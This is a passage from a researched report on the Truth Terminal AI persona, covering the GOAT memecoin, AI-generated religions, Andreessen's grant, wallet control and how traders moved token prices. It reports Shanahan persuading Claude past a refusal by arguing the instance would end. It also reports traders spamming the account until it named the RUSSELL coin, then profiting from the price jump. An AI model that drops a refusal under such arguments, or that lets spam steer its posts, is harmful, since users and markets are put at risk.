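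Land's 2015 definition is easier to apply. He described hyperstition as a positive feedback circuit that includes culture. Unlike a superstition, which is merely false, a hyperstition makes itself true by existing as an idea. For example, if a rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, some depositors rush to withdraw their money because they believe it, and others because they want to get theirs out before the believers do. The bank runs short of cash, which makes the rumor look well founded, and more depositors withdraw. Land thought capitalism was especially sensitive to such loops because it depends so much on confidence.

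Shanahan and Singler call GOAT "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition". An account promised to write Goatseus Maximus into existence, strangers acted on the promise, and in little more than a week GOAT had a nominal value of over $500 million. They connect this with the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to attribute human qualities to a conversational program, which is named after a simple 1966 chatbot whose users became attached to it. They worry about the two together because a rumor is more compelling when it seems to come from a strange new mind, and they find the social consequences hard to predict.

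Their description fits, but what came true is less impressive than it suggests. The account announced a species, and a coin with the same name appeared. The coin's price depended on belief, as every memecoin's does, but the truth of the gospel's claims about God and existence did not. The account also announced many things that had no such effect, including a film about the Goatse Singularity and a token called TRUTH, so telling the story as a fulfilled prophecy means picking the announcement that worked.

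A plainer explanation is that people repeated the meme because they could profit from it. According to Blockworks, Ayrey wrote at the time that the coin gave people "an extra incentive" to pass the meme around. When GOAT traded at around 30 cents, a one-cent rise was worth $100 to someone with 10,000 coins, and posting about goatse cost nothing. By Blockworks' count, the ten largest holders had only about a tenth of the supply, so many people probably had this incentive. They didn't need to believe in the gospel, or even think that other buyers did, as long as they expected someone to pay more for the coin later.

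Two other coins suggest that the gospel was not the main reason for GOAT's rise. On 21 October Truth Terminal briefly endorsed a token called RUSSELL, which rose by 30% within hours, according to *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*. Fartcoin, named after one of the persona's favorite subjects, later passed GOAT's highest valuation. Neither had a scripture, a paper or three months of preaching behind it, so both should have done much worse if the gospel had been the main reason. The timing also supports this conclusion, because the account preached about goatse from July to October without attracting a great rush of converts until within days of GOAT's launch.

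The financial explanation doesn't show why traders settled on GOAT rather than some other memecoin. Its unusual backstory mattered here, since the gospel probably determined which coin got noticed, and the prospect of profit then drove most of the buying. A defender of hyperstition could reply that profit is how the loop runs in a market, and Land would probably have agreed. But then "hyperstition" covers every speculative bubble, and it explains the crash as easily as the rise, since lost confidence also feeds on itself.

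Hyperstition can also work through training data, without needing believers. Language models learn from stories about AI, so the stories people publish now affect the characters that later models play. Shanahan and Singler describe enthusiasts who hope to make future models kinder by publishing stories about benevolent ones. Ayrey told Agnew that he would like to see "several trillion really aspirational tokens" in circulation for this purpose. The gospel has already spread this way on a small scale: two instances of Claude wrote it, Ayrey trained Llama on it, and the trained model promoted it. But Ayrey had full control of that fine-tuning data, and it contained only roughly 125 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what he has in mind. It would be much harder to do the same to the general training data of companies that filter what they collect.

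### Crustafarianism and the spiral

In early 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them, produced a religion called Crustafarianism. Its name and its talk of molting refer to the lobster mascot of the software that many of the agents ran on. In *AI "religion" mocks the Christian faith, Pope Leo urges no AI-generated homilies*, Delaney lists its virtues, which include resurrection, documentation, iteration, witness and symbiosis. Several of these suit software better than people. Documentation and resurrection are close to practical advice for an agent that loses its working memory at the end of each session, because it has to write things down so that the next session can continue from there. Delaney also describes a program for shaping AI through shared identity and values instead of rules about asking users for permission.

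The "spiral" beliefs of 2025 grew out of private conversations between people and chatbots. Sify's *spiralism the cult like belief system emerging from ai*, which summarizes a Rolling Stone investigation, describes followers on Discord, Telegram and Reddit who adopted spiral symbols and reinterpreted physics and consciousness in ways chatbots suggested. They denied inventing any of it and said the chatbots had "revealed" it to them.

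This origin resembles that of the backrooms dialogues, except that a person takes the place of one Claude. A user who finds the answers profound will ask for more, which keeps the feedback loop going. In Shanahan's conversation, Claude refused to go deeper into "total annihilation and ego death" because it might be psychologically unhealthy, but continued after he argued that the instance would cease to exist afterward and there would be no consequences. Shanahan was a researcher who knew what he was doing, but a user in the middle of a revelation might make the same argument in earnest. Shanahan and Singler point out that spiritualists once needed a medium to reach a non-human voice, whereas anyone with access to a chatbot can now reach one directly.

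The three audiences were different. The Goatse Gospel had one public preacher, and its followers could all see the same posts and laugh at them together. Crustafarianism circulated mainly among agents, and its human audience seems to have been onlookers, some amused and others, like Delaney, offended on behalf of Christianity. The agents' owners could also prompt them, so it is unclear how much of the religion the agents came up with unaided. Spiral believers each received a personal version from a chatbot that answered them directly, with no operator to discard bad outputs. Of the three, Crustafarianism originated with the least human involvement, but the spiral beliefs have the best evidence of sincere human followers.

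The spiral and similar beliefs are also the most worrying, because of their possible effects on mental health. People who bought GOAT near its peak and kept it lost nearly all the money they put in, but there is little sign that the gospel itself hurt anyone, and none that Crustafarianism did. In 2025, Church Times reported that a Reddit forum had banned more than 100 users over beliefs about AI gods, and described one reported case of psychosis. It didn't connect these cases to the spiral by name, and a ban isn't evidence of illness. People who are already becoming ill may also be more likely to believe in an AI god, so the chatbot may not have caused their illness. *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, a journal article on spiritual beliefs about AI, discusses believers who show no signs of paranoia or delusion, and attributes their beliefs partly to people's ordinary readiness to detect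 minds. Nobody knows what share of spiral believers are like them.

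## Who gave Truth Terminal money, and who controlled it?

Truth Terminal's money came mainly from Andreessen and from strangers, and a human held the keys to all of it. Andreessen sent bitcoin in July 2024, when few people had heard of the account. Strangers sent memecoins from October onward, and at their peak these were worth over a thousand times as much as the bitcoin on paper.

### The exchange with Andreessen

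According to The Information, Andreessen began by joking with the account and flattering it. After he posted "FREE @truth_terminal" on 8 July, the account posted that he might buy it and release it. Blockworks reports that it also said it would "buy marc andreessen". Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead.

Ettinger's Daily Dot article *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...* reproduces the rough budget the model gave in reply. The budget listed a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for Ayrey as "a token of appreciation" for looking after the model. The two priced items total $30,000 to $45,000, so a $50,000 grant would have left $5,000 to $20,000 for the processor and Ayrey. The list looks more like a plausible imitation of a grant application than a costed plan. For example, it included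 "a CPU to call my own", but a model the size of Llama 70B normally runs on graphics chips.

The account then posted a bitcoin address. Andreessen answered "Your terms are accepted", as Index.vn quotes him, and on 9 July he sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, or $50,000 at about $57,700 per bitcoin. Ayrey confirmed the money had arrived, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

By the next day, the persona planned to use the money to pay for computing, upgrade its capabilities, set up a Discord server and hire some humans, Walker (2024) reported in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*. When Know Your Meme asked it directly, it said it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then get him elected prime minister of New Zealand, which it gave a better than even chance. Another branch might have named a different plan, so anyone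 who wanted to spend the money as the persona wished would first have to choose among its answers.

### A grant, not an investment

Andreessen described the payment in October, after GOAT had surged and people had begun linking him to it. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes him calling it a personal, "no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to the persona and Ayrey. He received no shares in return, and he said he owned no GOAT.

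Andreessen gave a longer account on the podcast he hosts with Ben Horowitz, his partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The fullest text is ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), an edited transcript translated back from Chinese, so small details may be off. Andreessen said he first thought of sending the bot a term sheet, which sets out the terms of a venture investment, but decided against it because this was a random bot without a coherent business plan. He also acknowledged that sending money to the bot really meant sending it to Ayrey, even though he had negotiated with the bot.

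Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) makes the same point more sharply, claiming that Andreessen knew he was funding a person and that both men played up the robot story for the audience. That seems largely right. Andreessen also said on the podcast that he and his firm had been giving small research grants to independent AI tinkerers, so funding Ayrey was in character. The model's posts still mattered, because Andreessen found them funny and might never have heard of Ayrey without them.

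Andreessen at first suspected that Ayrey was a comic genius writing the posts himself, and he raised his doubts with Ayrey in private. Ayrey sent him many chat logs, and Andreessen came to believe that a model produced the material. Otherwise, he joked, Ayrey was the funniest person in the world or had a great deal of free time. ChainCatcher's transcript attributes the suspicion and the joke to Horowitz, probably by mistake, because Andreessen continues the same story in his next turn.

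It is unclear how much of this checking came before the grant. The transcript mentions a few months of private messages to Ayrey, in a line also printed under Horowitz's name. Index.vn attributes the messages to Andreessen and places them before the payment. But the account first posted on 17 June, and the bitcoin arrived about three weeks later, on 9 July. Elsewhere in the transcript, Andreessen says the account had been active for eight or nine months when it had been active for four, so either he misremembered or the translation is wrong. He probably did some checking in June and July and the rest afterward. The logs also came from Ayrey himself, and they could show who wrote the posts but not who would control the money.

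Investors later put $500,000 into Upward Spiral, Ayrey's research lab, to pay for its work. This money was separate from Andreessen's grant, which went to the persona's bitcoin address before the lab had any public role. Solana Compass's guide *Truth Terminal*, citing the BBC, describes the lab's funders as two venture firms and one private backer.

### From one bitcoin payment to 300 tokens

Ettinger noticed that whoever controlled the bitcoin wallet had soon moved most of the grant through a series of other wallets. This could be ordinary, because a bitcoin payment has to use up the whole of an earlier receipt, as a shopper hands over an entire banknote, and the change often goes to a new address with the same owner. If Ayrey spent $1,000 of the grant, the ledger could show all 0.866 bitcoin leaving the original address, with $49,000 of it going to a new one. A few more payments would produce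 a chain of addresses. The ledger alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a transfer to safer storage or a sale.

Truth Terminal's later fortune came from gifts of memecoins, not from trading the original $50,000. A skeptic whom Ettinger quotes said the wallet was full "because people send it memecoins for free". The gifts went to a second wallet, on Solana. By late October it held over 300 different tokens, most of them with no real value, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. The newsletter compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone inspecting it would see the name of any coin sent there next to GOAT.

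One of these gifts was half the supply of a token called SCOOP. Traders searching the Infinite Backrooms logs had found a passage that outlined the token, in which the speaker asked to hold half of it. Somebody then created SCOOP and sent that half to Truth Terminal's wallet. It was nominally worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day.

### Why the reported totals differ

| Date | Reported value | What the figure reflects |
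|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $300,000 | Mostly GOAT, in a post that Ettinger quotes |
| 16 October 2024 | Just under $500,000 | Mostly GOAT, as Ettinger reports |
| December 2024 | $37.5 million | Many gifted tokens, in press reports |
| January 2025 | $43 million | A portfolio of gifted tokens, according to CryptoRank |
| Early 2025 | Over $66 million | The peak in blockchain data that the BBC cited, as Solana Compass reports |

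Price changes explain much of the difference. The wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT in October. When GOAT's market capitalization was $150 million, each coin cost about 15 cents and the holding was worth about $290,000. At $250 million, it was worth about $480,000. These values nearly match the first two figures in the table, so the wallet probably received very little between them and gained nearly $200,000 because the coin's price rose.

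The totals also depend on which tokens the analyst includes. On the day of the SCOOP gift, GOAT's market capitalization was over $800 million, which made the GOAT in the wallet worth about $1.5 million. An analyst could reasonably have reported more than $8.5 million by counting SCOOP at its morning price, or less than a fifth of that by excluding it as unsellable. CryptoRank qualifies its $43 million estimate by noting that the owner couldn't readily sell the tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them.

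The reported value of the holdings also depends on which addresses a tracker follows. After a hacker took over Ayrey's personal X account on 29 October 2024, the team moved the persona's funds to new wallets, although the hacker had not reached the funds. A tracker that followed only the old address would have shown a sudden collapse, while one that followed both old and new addresses might have counted some tokens twice. Another reported peak, $50 million, may come from an earlier date than the $66 million peak or from a different list of wallets.

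By October 2026, GOAT had fallen to about 1.4 cents. At that price, the 1.93 million GOAT that made Truth Terminal a "millionaire" would be worth about $27,000, roughly half of what Andreessen gave. That figure excludes the GOAT that the persona's managers bought in 2025 and the other assets they held.

### Who held the keys

Andreessen recounts that the model wrote about owning a bitcoin wallet before it had one, and that Ayrey then gave it one. Ayrey confirmed in July 2024 that he had created the bitcoin wallet, and DL News concluded that he appeared to have created the Solana wallet too. Conor Grogan of the crypto exchange Coinbase offered to help set up a secure wallet. In October Ayrey acknowledged that he managed the persona's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*.

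The model could not authorize a payment. Blockworks wrote in late October that the real change would come if someone gave it the power to sign transactions. Ayrey talked that month about letting the model see its balance and act on it, but seeing the balance would not have let it sign transactions. Giving the signing key to a persona like this one would be risky, because a language model can repeat anything in its context and this one was answering strangers in public.

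Solana Compass, citing TechCrunch, reports that by December 2024 funds could move only after Ayrey and other members of a "Truth Terminal council" approved. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reports that Ayrey described the members as highly ethical humans who would serve as the persona's agents and advocates, and also as training data.

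Sign-off can work in two ways. Some wallets require several keys, for instance any three out of five, and the blockchain rejects a payment with fewer signatures, so no single member can take the money. Alternatively, the members vote and one person carries out the decision with the only key, which means that person can ignore the vote. It is unclear which arrangement the council used, so its existence doesn't show whether Ayrey could have moved the money alone.

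The best-documented decision was to sell part of the Fartcoin holdings in January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that a financial committee and Ayrey discussed how to manage the holdings without disturbing the market, then accepted an anonymous buyer's offer. They completed the sale on 21 January over the counter, meaning the two sides agreed on it directly instead of trading on an open exchange. The buyer promised not to resell in a way that would affect the price. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, values the sale at $25 million. Large private buyers often get a discount, so if this figure uses the market price, the persona's managers may have received less.

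The precautions only partly worked. According to Amaral, Fartcoin fell 13% in the day around the announcement, and GOAT rose 16% after Ayrey disclosed that some of the proceeds had been spent on more GOAT.

That purchase also shows a conflict of interest, because Ayrey was approving the persona's posts and helping to decide what it bought while holding the same coin himself. In October 2024, Blockworks estimated that he and the persona together held about 0.3% of all GOAT, all of it received as gifts. Subtracting the persona's share from that total of about three million coins leaves roughly one million for Ayrey. If he still had them in January, the day's rise added over $40,000 to their value. Ayrey had said he kept his own stake "deliberately low", and in January he pledged to donate his GOAT to Truth Terminal when circumstances allowed. Both statements suggest that he saw the problem,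 though he set no date for the donation.

### What the money bought

The clearest case of spending on the persona's stated wishes is also the smallest. According to Andreessen, the model complained that it couldn't make images and negotiated with Ayrey to pay him $1,000 of the grant for a connection to an image generator. Ayrey built the tool, and the account began to post pictures. He was both the seller and the person who released the payment. This hardly matters for $1,000 and a working tool, but the same arrangement would be much more troubling with $25 million.

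After the Fartcoin sale, Ayrey said the persona's new foundation could afford to hire a team, give grants and buy graphics chips. These would serve the model's requests for computing power and improvement, but his statement does not show that the foundation has spent money on them. The model's more colorful requests, such as a server farm in a lush forest beside a stream, apparently remain unfulfilled.

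Index.vn compares Truth Terminal's fortune to a child star's trust fund and reports that Ayrey discusses spending with the model. These discussions give him limited guidance because he trained the model and can ask it again if he dislikes an answer. By 2025, according to Pirate Wires, Truth Terminal was repeatedly offering to give him all of its memecoin money, an offer that a child star's trustee would probably face legal action for accepting.

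## How did the GOAT token come to be worth hundreds of millions?

An unknown person created GOAT on pump.fun on 10 October 2024 for less than two dollars. Six days later its market capitalization was about $300 million. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin within hours of its launch, and without that endorsement it would probably have been only a modest success. Market capitalization exaggerates the money involved, though, because it can rise by hundreds of millions of dollars when buyers have put in only a few million.

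### The night of the launch

The LessWrong reconstruction places the main events within about three and a quarter hours. It gives no time zone, but its times for July seem to be western European. If these are too, it was still the afternoon or evening of 10 October in the United States.

- 10:11 p.m.: Truth Terminal posted about its imaginary new species, Goatseus Maximus.
- 11:17 p.m.: A crypto enthusiast sent the account a link to a new coin of that name.
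- 1:16 a.m.: Ayrey asked the account whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any.
- 1:28 a.m.: The account endorsed the coin.

The crypto news site Unchained reports that the coin appeared "a few hours" after the first post, but someone linked to it at 11:17, so it must have existed by then. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* reports that several users replied to the account with "Manifestation complete" and the coin's contract address, the string of characters that identifies it on the blockchain.

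Ayrey told the account that it had apparently "goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin". ("Degens", short for degenerates, is what reckless crypto traders call themselves.) The account replied that they should also build a goatse metaverse, where it would buy a virtual house. In a post that CoinDesk dates to 11 October, it wrote more directly, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." Ayrey's message had prompted the first endorsement, and he approved the account's posts, so the persona did not discover and recommend the coin entirely on its own.

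### From $19,500 to $1.36 billion and back

The early figures below come from CoinDesk, Unchained and Fortune (2024), and those for December 2024 come from a second Fortune article. Two automated market pages, MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus* and Walen's *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)* (2026), cover September 2025 and September 2026.

| Date | Market capitalization | Source |
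|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, lowest price | $19,500 | CoinMarketCap |
| Just before the account promoted the coin | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 16 October 2024 | $268 million, after a high of $346 million | Unchained |
| About 22 October 2024 | $450 million | Blockworks |
| 24 October 2024 | $722 million | Fortune |
| 17 November 2024, highest price | $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December 2024 | $510 million | Fortune |
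| 4 September 2025 | $78.5 million | MarketBeat |
| 25 September 2026 | $19.5 million | Walen |
| October 2026 | $14.1 million | CoinGecko |

GOAT's value rose unevenly. It lost more than a fifth of its value within a day on 16 October, and Blockworks put it above $800 million at one point less than two weeks after launch. It fell by more than 60% in the month after its November peak.

People still trade GOAT, but mostly through perpetual futures, contracts that let them bet on the price without owning the coin. CoinGecko shows about $1.3 million a day in ordinary purchases and sales, compared with $120 million on 16 October 2024. Futures trading is 28 times larger than the current ordinary trading.

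### How pump.fun launches a token

Pump.fun opened in January 2024. By November its users had created over three million tokens, or about seven a minute, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). Creating a token costs little because the creator doesn't have to supply any money for people to trade against. Instead, people buy the first tokens at a price set by a formula called a bonding curve, which raises the price with each purchase.

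*Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula as it worked in September 2025. The platform creates one billion tokens, offers about 793 million for sale and keeps 207 million in reserve. The formula starts as though buyers had already paid in 30 SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and the resulting opening price values the whole supply at about 28 SOL. As people buy, the amount of SOL rises and the number of tokens left falls, so the price climbs. Holders can sell their tokens back to the curve, which lowers the price.

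Once buyers have put in 85 real SOL, the token "graduates". The platform puts those 85 SOL and the reserved tokens into a liquidity pool, where trading continues. In 2024 these pools, including GOAT's, were on Raydium, a separate Solana exchange. The price at graduation is almost 15 times the opening price. The market capitalization is about 411 SOL, or roughly $69,000 by the usual estimate, which is nearly five times what buyers have paid in.

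Marino and colleagues counted 655,770 new tokens in a month, of which only 4,338 graduated. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) covers every pump.fun launch over 88 hours in September 2026, and 53% of those with complete records never held more than one SOL. When Truth Terminal began promoting GOAT, the coin was already worth about 26 times the usual graduation value, so it had outperformed more than 99% of pump.fun tokens.

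### How a liquidity pool sets the price

A liquidity pool holds two assets, such as SOL and GOAT, and anyone can exchange one for the other. Usually, the amount of SOL in the pool multiplied by the amount of GOAT must stay the same after each trade, apart from fees. The price of one GOAT in SOL is the amount of SOL in the pool divided by the amount of GOAT.

Suppose a pool holds 100 units of money and 1,000,000 of the 10,000,000 tokens in existence. Each token costs 0.0001 units, so the market capitalization is 1,000 units. The product of the pool's two balances must stay constant at 100 × 1,000,000, or 100 million.

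Someone now buys tokens with 10 units of money. The pool then holds 110 units, so it can keep only 100 million ÷ 110, or about 909,091 tokens, and the buyer gets the other 90,909. The price rises 21%, to 110 ÷ 909,091, or 0.000121. Market capitalization is calculated by applying that price to every token in existence, including the nine million that were never in the pool, so a purchase of 10 units adds 210 to it.

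Selling a large holding is much harder. Suppose someone owns 5,000,000 tokens, worth 500 at the market price, and sells them all into the original pool. The pool then holds 6,000,000 tokens and is left with only 100 million ÷ 6,000,000, or 16.67, units of money. The seller gets the other 83.33.

| State of the pool | Money | Tokens | Price | Market capitalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
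| After a purchase for 10 | 110 | 909,091 | 0.000121 | 1,210 |
| After a sale of 5,000,000 tokens instead | 16.67 | 6,000,000 | 0.0000028 | 28 |

The seller could never have received 500, because the pool only had 100 to begin with.

GOAT's pools were also small relative to its market capitalization. On 16 October 2024, when the coin's market capitalization was $268 million, Unchained found $5.6 million in its two main pools on Raydium. Such figures usually count both sides of a pool, so this was probably about $2.8 million in SOL and 10 million GOAT. The 50 largest holders had 30.5% of all GOAT, nominally worth $82 million. If they had sold everything into those two pools, they would have received about $2.7 million, or 3% of the nominal value. If nobody had been selling, about $1.2 million of purchases would have doubled the price and added $268 million to the market capitalization.

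These estimates are rough, because GOAT also traded elsewhere and new buyers would have stepped in as the price fell. A small holder would also have pushed the price down much less by selling. Truth Terminal's 1.93 million coins, nominally worth about $520,000 that day, would have fetched about $440,000 from the same two pools, which supports Lazar's view that the persona could have turned a good part of its holding into cash.

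### What the endorsement added

GOAT rose about ninetyfold from its lowest price before Truth Terminal promoted it, and about 170-fold in the five days afterward. The persona may have caused part of the first rise, even before it endorsed the coin. The coin took its name from one of the account's posts, and people advertised it in the replies, so its first buyers may have been betting on an endorsement.

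GOAT's price in turn influenced the account's endorsement. According to CoinDesk, holders tagged the account constantly, and they had more reason to lobby it as their coins gained value.

Marino and colleagues compare the market for new tokens to John Maynard Keynes's "beauty contest", in which newspaper readers win a prize for picking the faces that other readers will pick. An endorsement can therefore move the price even if no one trusts the endorser's judgment.

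Much of the later rise had additional causes. The press covered the story, and Andreessen's statement that he had nothing to do with GOAT brought it more publicity. Traders still promoted the coin, wrongly, as the first "VC-backed, AI-endorsed token". Several large exchanges listed GOAT over the following month, as CoinGape reports, so many more people could buy it. Other memecoins were rising too. Two popular ones, Popcat and "cat in a dogs world", gained over 20% in the week before 24 October, though this was far less than GOAT's gain. GOAT peaked in November, five weeks after the endorsement and during a wider crypto rally, so a few posts from October probably don't explain the whole rise.

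Strangers sent other coins to Truth Terminal's wallet, but on 16 October the account was still promoting only GOAT. Most of those other coins were worthless, which suggests that the endorsement mattered a great deal. This isn't a fair comparison, though, because GOAT was already doing far better than most new tokens when the account started promoting it.

### Russell, timed to the second

A small coin called RUSSELL provides a cleaner test. Strangers had named the coin, which was on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, after the dog of Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange. On 23 October 2024, Armstrong asked Truth Terminal whether it needed its own wallet. The account replied that he should first tell everyone about Russell, and asked what species Russell was.

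CoinDesk's *Crypto Traders Apparently Spam Truth Terminal Into Pumping Coin* (2024) reproduces a timeline posted by a trader called Miya:

- 01:33:49 UTC: A wallet made the largest purchase of RUSSELL in days.
- 01:35:21 UTC: Truth Terminal posted its reply to Armstrong.
- 01:36:53 UTC: The same wallet sold into the jump.

The purchase came 92 seconds before the post and the sale came 92 seconds after. Ayrey confirmed that someone had spammed the account with the word "Russell" until the model picked it up. The buyer may well have sent the spam, but the timing alone can't prove it. *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024), by the blockchain analytics company Arkham, describes a trader who spent $7,500 two minutes before the post and made about $20,000 by selling over the next two hours. Arkham gives a different wallet address from Miya's, so this may have been a second trader or the same one using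 several wallets. Arkham's trader had also bought and sold RUSSELL a week earlier, at a small loss.

RUSSELL rose about 600%, according to *Base Meme Coin Surges 600% After "Terminal of Truths" Mention* (Hoang, 2024). Its market capitalization briefly passed $10 million, then fell to $1.9 million within a few hours. The LessWrong reconstruction says that a brief endorsement on 21 October raised the price by 30%. The date is wrong, and the account had asked a question about a dog, not recommended a coin. But the 30% may be the gain that remained after a few hours. A 600% rise to $10 million implies a starting value of about $1.4 million, and $1.9 million is roughly a third more than that.

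This is good evidence that a post from the account could move a small coin sharply within minutes, since little else seems to have happened to RUSSELL in those three minutes apart from the suspicious purchase. Armstrong's part in the conversation may have helped, because some traders could have taken it as a hint from Coinbase. Protos' *Did 'AI' Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?* points out that traders were also primed to look for another GOAT. They had no such example on 10 October, so the effect on RUSSELL may have been larger than the account could have produced two weeks earlier. A mention by the persona was also not enough to keep a price up, as RUSSELL lost most of its gain within hours, while GOAT kept rising for five weeks.

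### Human influencers have similar effects

Researchers had found this rise and fall in coins promoted by people. Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Crypto-influencers*, studied about 36,000 tweets in which 180 prominent influencers discussed over 1,600 crypto assets in the two years to December 2022. Prices tended to rise at first and then fall. Bitcoinist put the later losses at nearly 7% within a month. In a summary from the Kelley School of Business, Merkley attributes the initial rise to investors' attention.

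Blockchain Research Lab's *The "Musk Effect"* (2022) examines 47 occasions on which Elon Musk tweeted about cryptocurrency. It uses an event study, which compares the price after an event with the price that the market's usual behavior would predict. Returns and trading volumes were unusually high shortly after the tweets.

Much of the gap between RUSSELL's 600% rise and the 7% fall probably comes from the size of the coins. In the pool described above, a purchase for 10 units raised the price by 21%, but the same purchase would raise it by only 0.2% in a pool 100 times as deep. An average over 1,600 assets also hides extreme cases such as GOAT and RUSSELL. *Credibility Matters* (2026), a study of crypto influencers, warns that one post about a coin with a low market capitalization can move its price and leave followers with heavy losses. A human with Truth Terminal's following might have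 had the same effect on RUSSELL.

An ordinary influencer could not have given GOAT its backstory, though. The novelty of that story could work only once or twice, but it attracted people who would never have noticed another celebrity coin.

### Fartcoin

Fartcoin became even larger than GOAT, and no single post explains its rise. The idea came from an Infinite Backrooms conversation in which a speaker called "truth-terminal" and its partner planned a coin and an "Initial Fartcoin Offering". According to CoinDesk's page on Fartcoin, the log is presented as a conversation between two instances of Claude, with "truth-terminal" as a character in it. The idea is therefore the persona's, although Claude may have written the lines.

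Traders searching the logs found the plan, and on 18 October 2024 somebody created the coin on pump.fun. The coin's website names no founder or company. The more ambitious parts of the plan, including a governing body called FartDAO, seem never to have been carried out.

Squiffs reported in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar* that Fartcoin tripled in a week in December, reaching $725 million, while GOAT fell 2%. Those prices don't fit the way traders had often treated Fartcoin, as a side bet that would follow GOAT's price. If the persona's popularity had been driving both coins, they should have risen together.

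Early buyers had sent Truth Terminal 2% of all Fartcoin, which made Truth Terminal the largest holder and gave people a reason to mention the two together. But SCOOP had a similar link to the persona and lost over a third of its value within a day. Such a link could get a coin noticed, but how the coin did after that depended mostly on traders. The endorsement of GOAT had a larger effect because it singled out one of many possible coins for traders to buy. It probably accounts for much of GOAT's jump from a couple of million dollars to hundreds of millions in the first week, and for much less of what followed.

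### Who owned GOAT, and who made money?

Ownership of GOAT was fairly spread out for a new coin. The ten largest holders had about 10% of the supply in late October 2024, according to Blockworks. A week earlier, when about 20,000 addresses held the token, the top 50 had 30.5%, according to Unchained. By contrast, the top ten addresses held over 97% of the governance token of World Liberty Financial, a crypto project backed by Donald Trump. Pump.fun's launch method helps explain the difference, since everyone, including the creator, has to buy tokens from the bonding curve.

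These counts can understate how concentrated ownership is, because one person can own many wallets. Gafarov found 23,710 groups of wallets on pump.fun that appeared to act together, but did not prove that each group had a single owner. The counts can also overstate concentration, because an exchange can hold coins for thousands of customers at a single address.

The best-documented winners bought very early. The Daily Hodl (2025) describes an anonymous trader who bought 11.1 million GOAT for $62,000 and sold them all for $5.2 million. CoinGape describes another who bought 1.5% of the supply for $58,000, a holding worth $7.5 million by early November. The Daily Hodl's source says the first trader bought when GOAT's market capitalization was below $2 million, but the trader's average price implies a capitalization of about $5.6 million. The second trader's average price implies about $3.9 million.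 Both are above the $1.8 million at which GOAT traded before the account promoted it, so these traders may have done much of their buying just after the promotion. If so, they needed speed and luck to make millions, but didn't need inside information.

Nobody has published a full account of the losses. GOAT pays its owners nothing, so any money one trader takes out has to come from other traders, and fees take a share of each trade. At October 2026 prices, people who kept their coins are ahead only if they bought when the market capitalization was below about $14 million, a level GOAT passed within its first six days. Someone who spent $1,000 at the peak would have about $10 left. CoinMarketCap counts 75,900 holders, nearly four times as many as in the first week, with an average holding of about $250.

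Studies of other memecoins found a similar pattern. Gafarov found that late buyers on pump.fun took out less than they put in, and calls early profit a transfer from later buyers to earlier ones. In Gafarov's simulations, traders who copied the early groups as soon as they spotted them lost money in all 32 versions of the strategy. Fewer than 500,000 people made money on Trump's memecoin, about $4 billion in total, according to an analysis by the blockchain data company Nansen reported in Fortune (2026). Most of them had bought in the first hours, and most ordinary buyers lost money.

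GOAT's buyers lost much less in total than the $1.35 billion by which its market capitalization fell. That figure includes paper losses for people who received coins for free or bought them for a fraction of a cent, and who could still come out ahead, as well as the money lost by people who bought at a dollar.

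## How much did Truth Terminal decide for itself?

As far as anyone can tell, the model wrote Truth Terminal's posts, Ayrey decided which drafts the public saw, and people made every payment. Who chose the subjects is less clear. The model brought up goatse constantly, but Ayrey had trained it on goatse, picked among its drafts and controlled which strangers it answered.

### From draft to post

Ayrey says the model reads its feed on X and drafts replies. He says he looks through the alternative drafts, asks for more if one is dangerous, and approves what the account posts. In October 2024 he also said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does not "inject messaging into its prompting", according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*.

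Ayrey's claim that he didn't write the tweets could be true even if he picked each one from twenty drafts. His claim that he didn't prompt the model can't be true in the broadest sense. The imitation terminal gave the model reminders, and Ayrey publicly asked the account whether it endorsed GOAT, which put his question into the text the model was continuing. He probably meant that he never told the model what opinion to post.

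Ayrey made these statements after the misspelling "grouops", in a post about meditating monks, frightened traders. GOAT fell by nearly 60% to 21 cents before recovering to 39 cents. He said the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate what it has read in that session. This is plausible, but he also had a reason to reassure people, because he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000 at the time, and the fall had just shown how much buyers cared whether a human was writing the posts.

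### "Without human involvement"

Many reports left out Ayrey's approval. The Donut (2024), a daily newsletter, reported on 29 October that he had set up the AI to operate autonomously on X and on certain blockchains. It also inaccurately described goatse as a meme involving goats. a16z's page for its podcast episode called Truth Terminal an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently", although Andreessen acknowledged in the episode that the grant had really gone to Ayrey.

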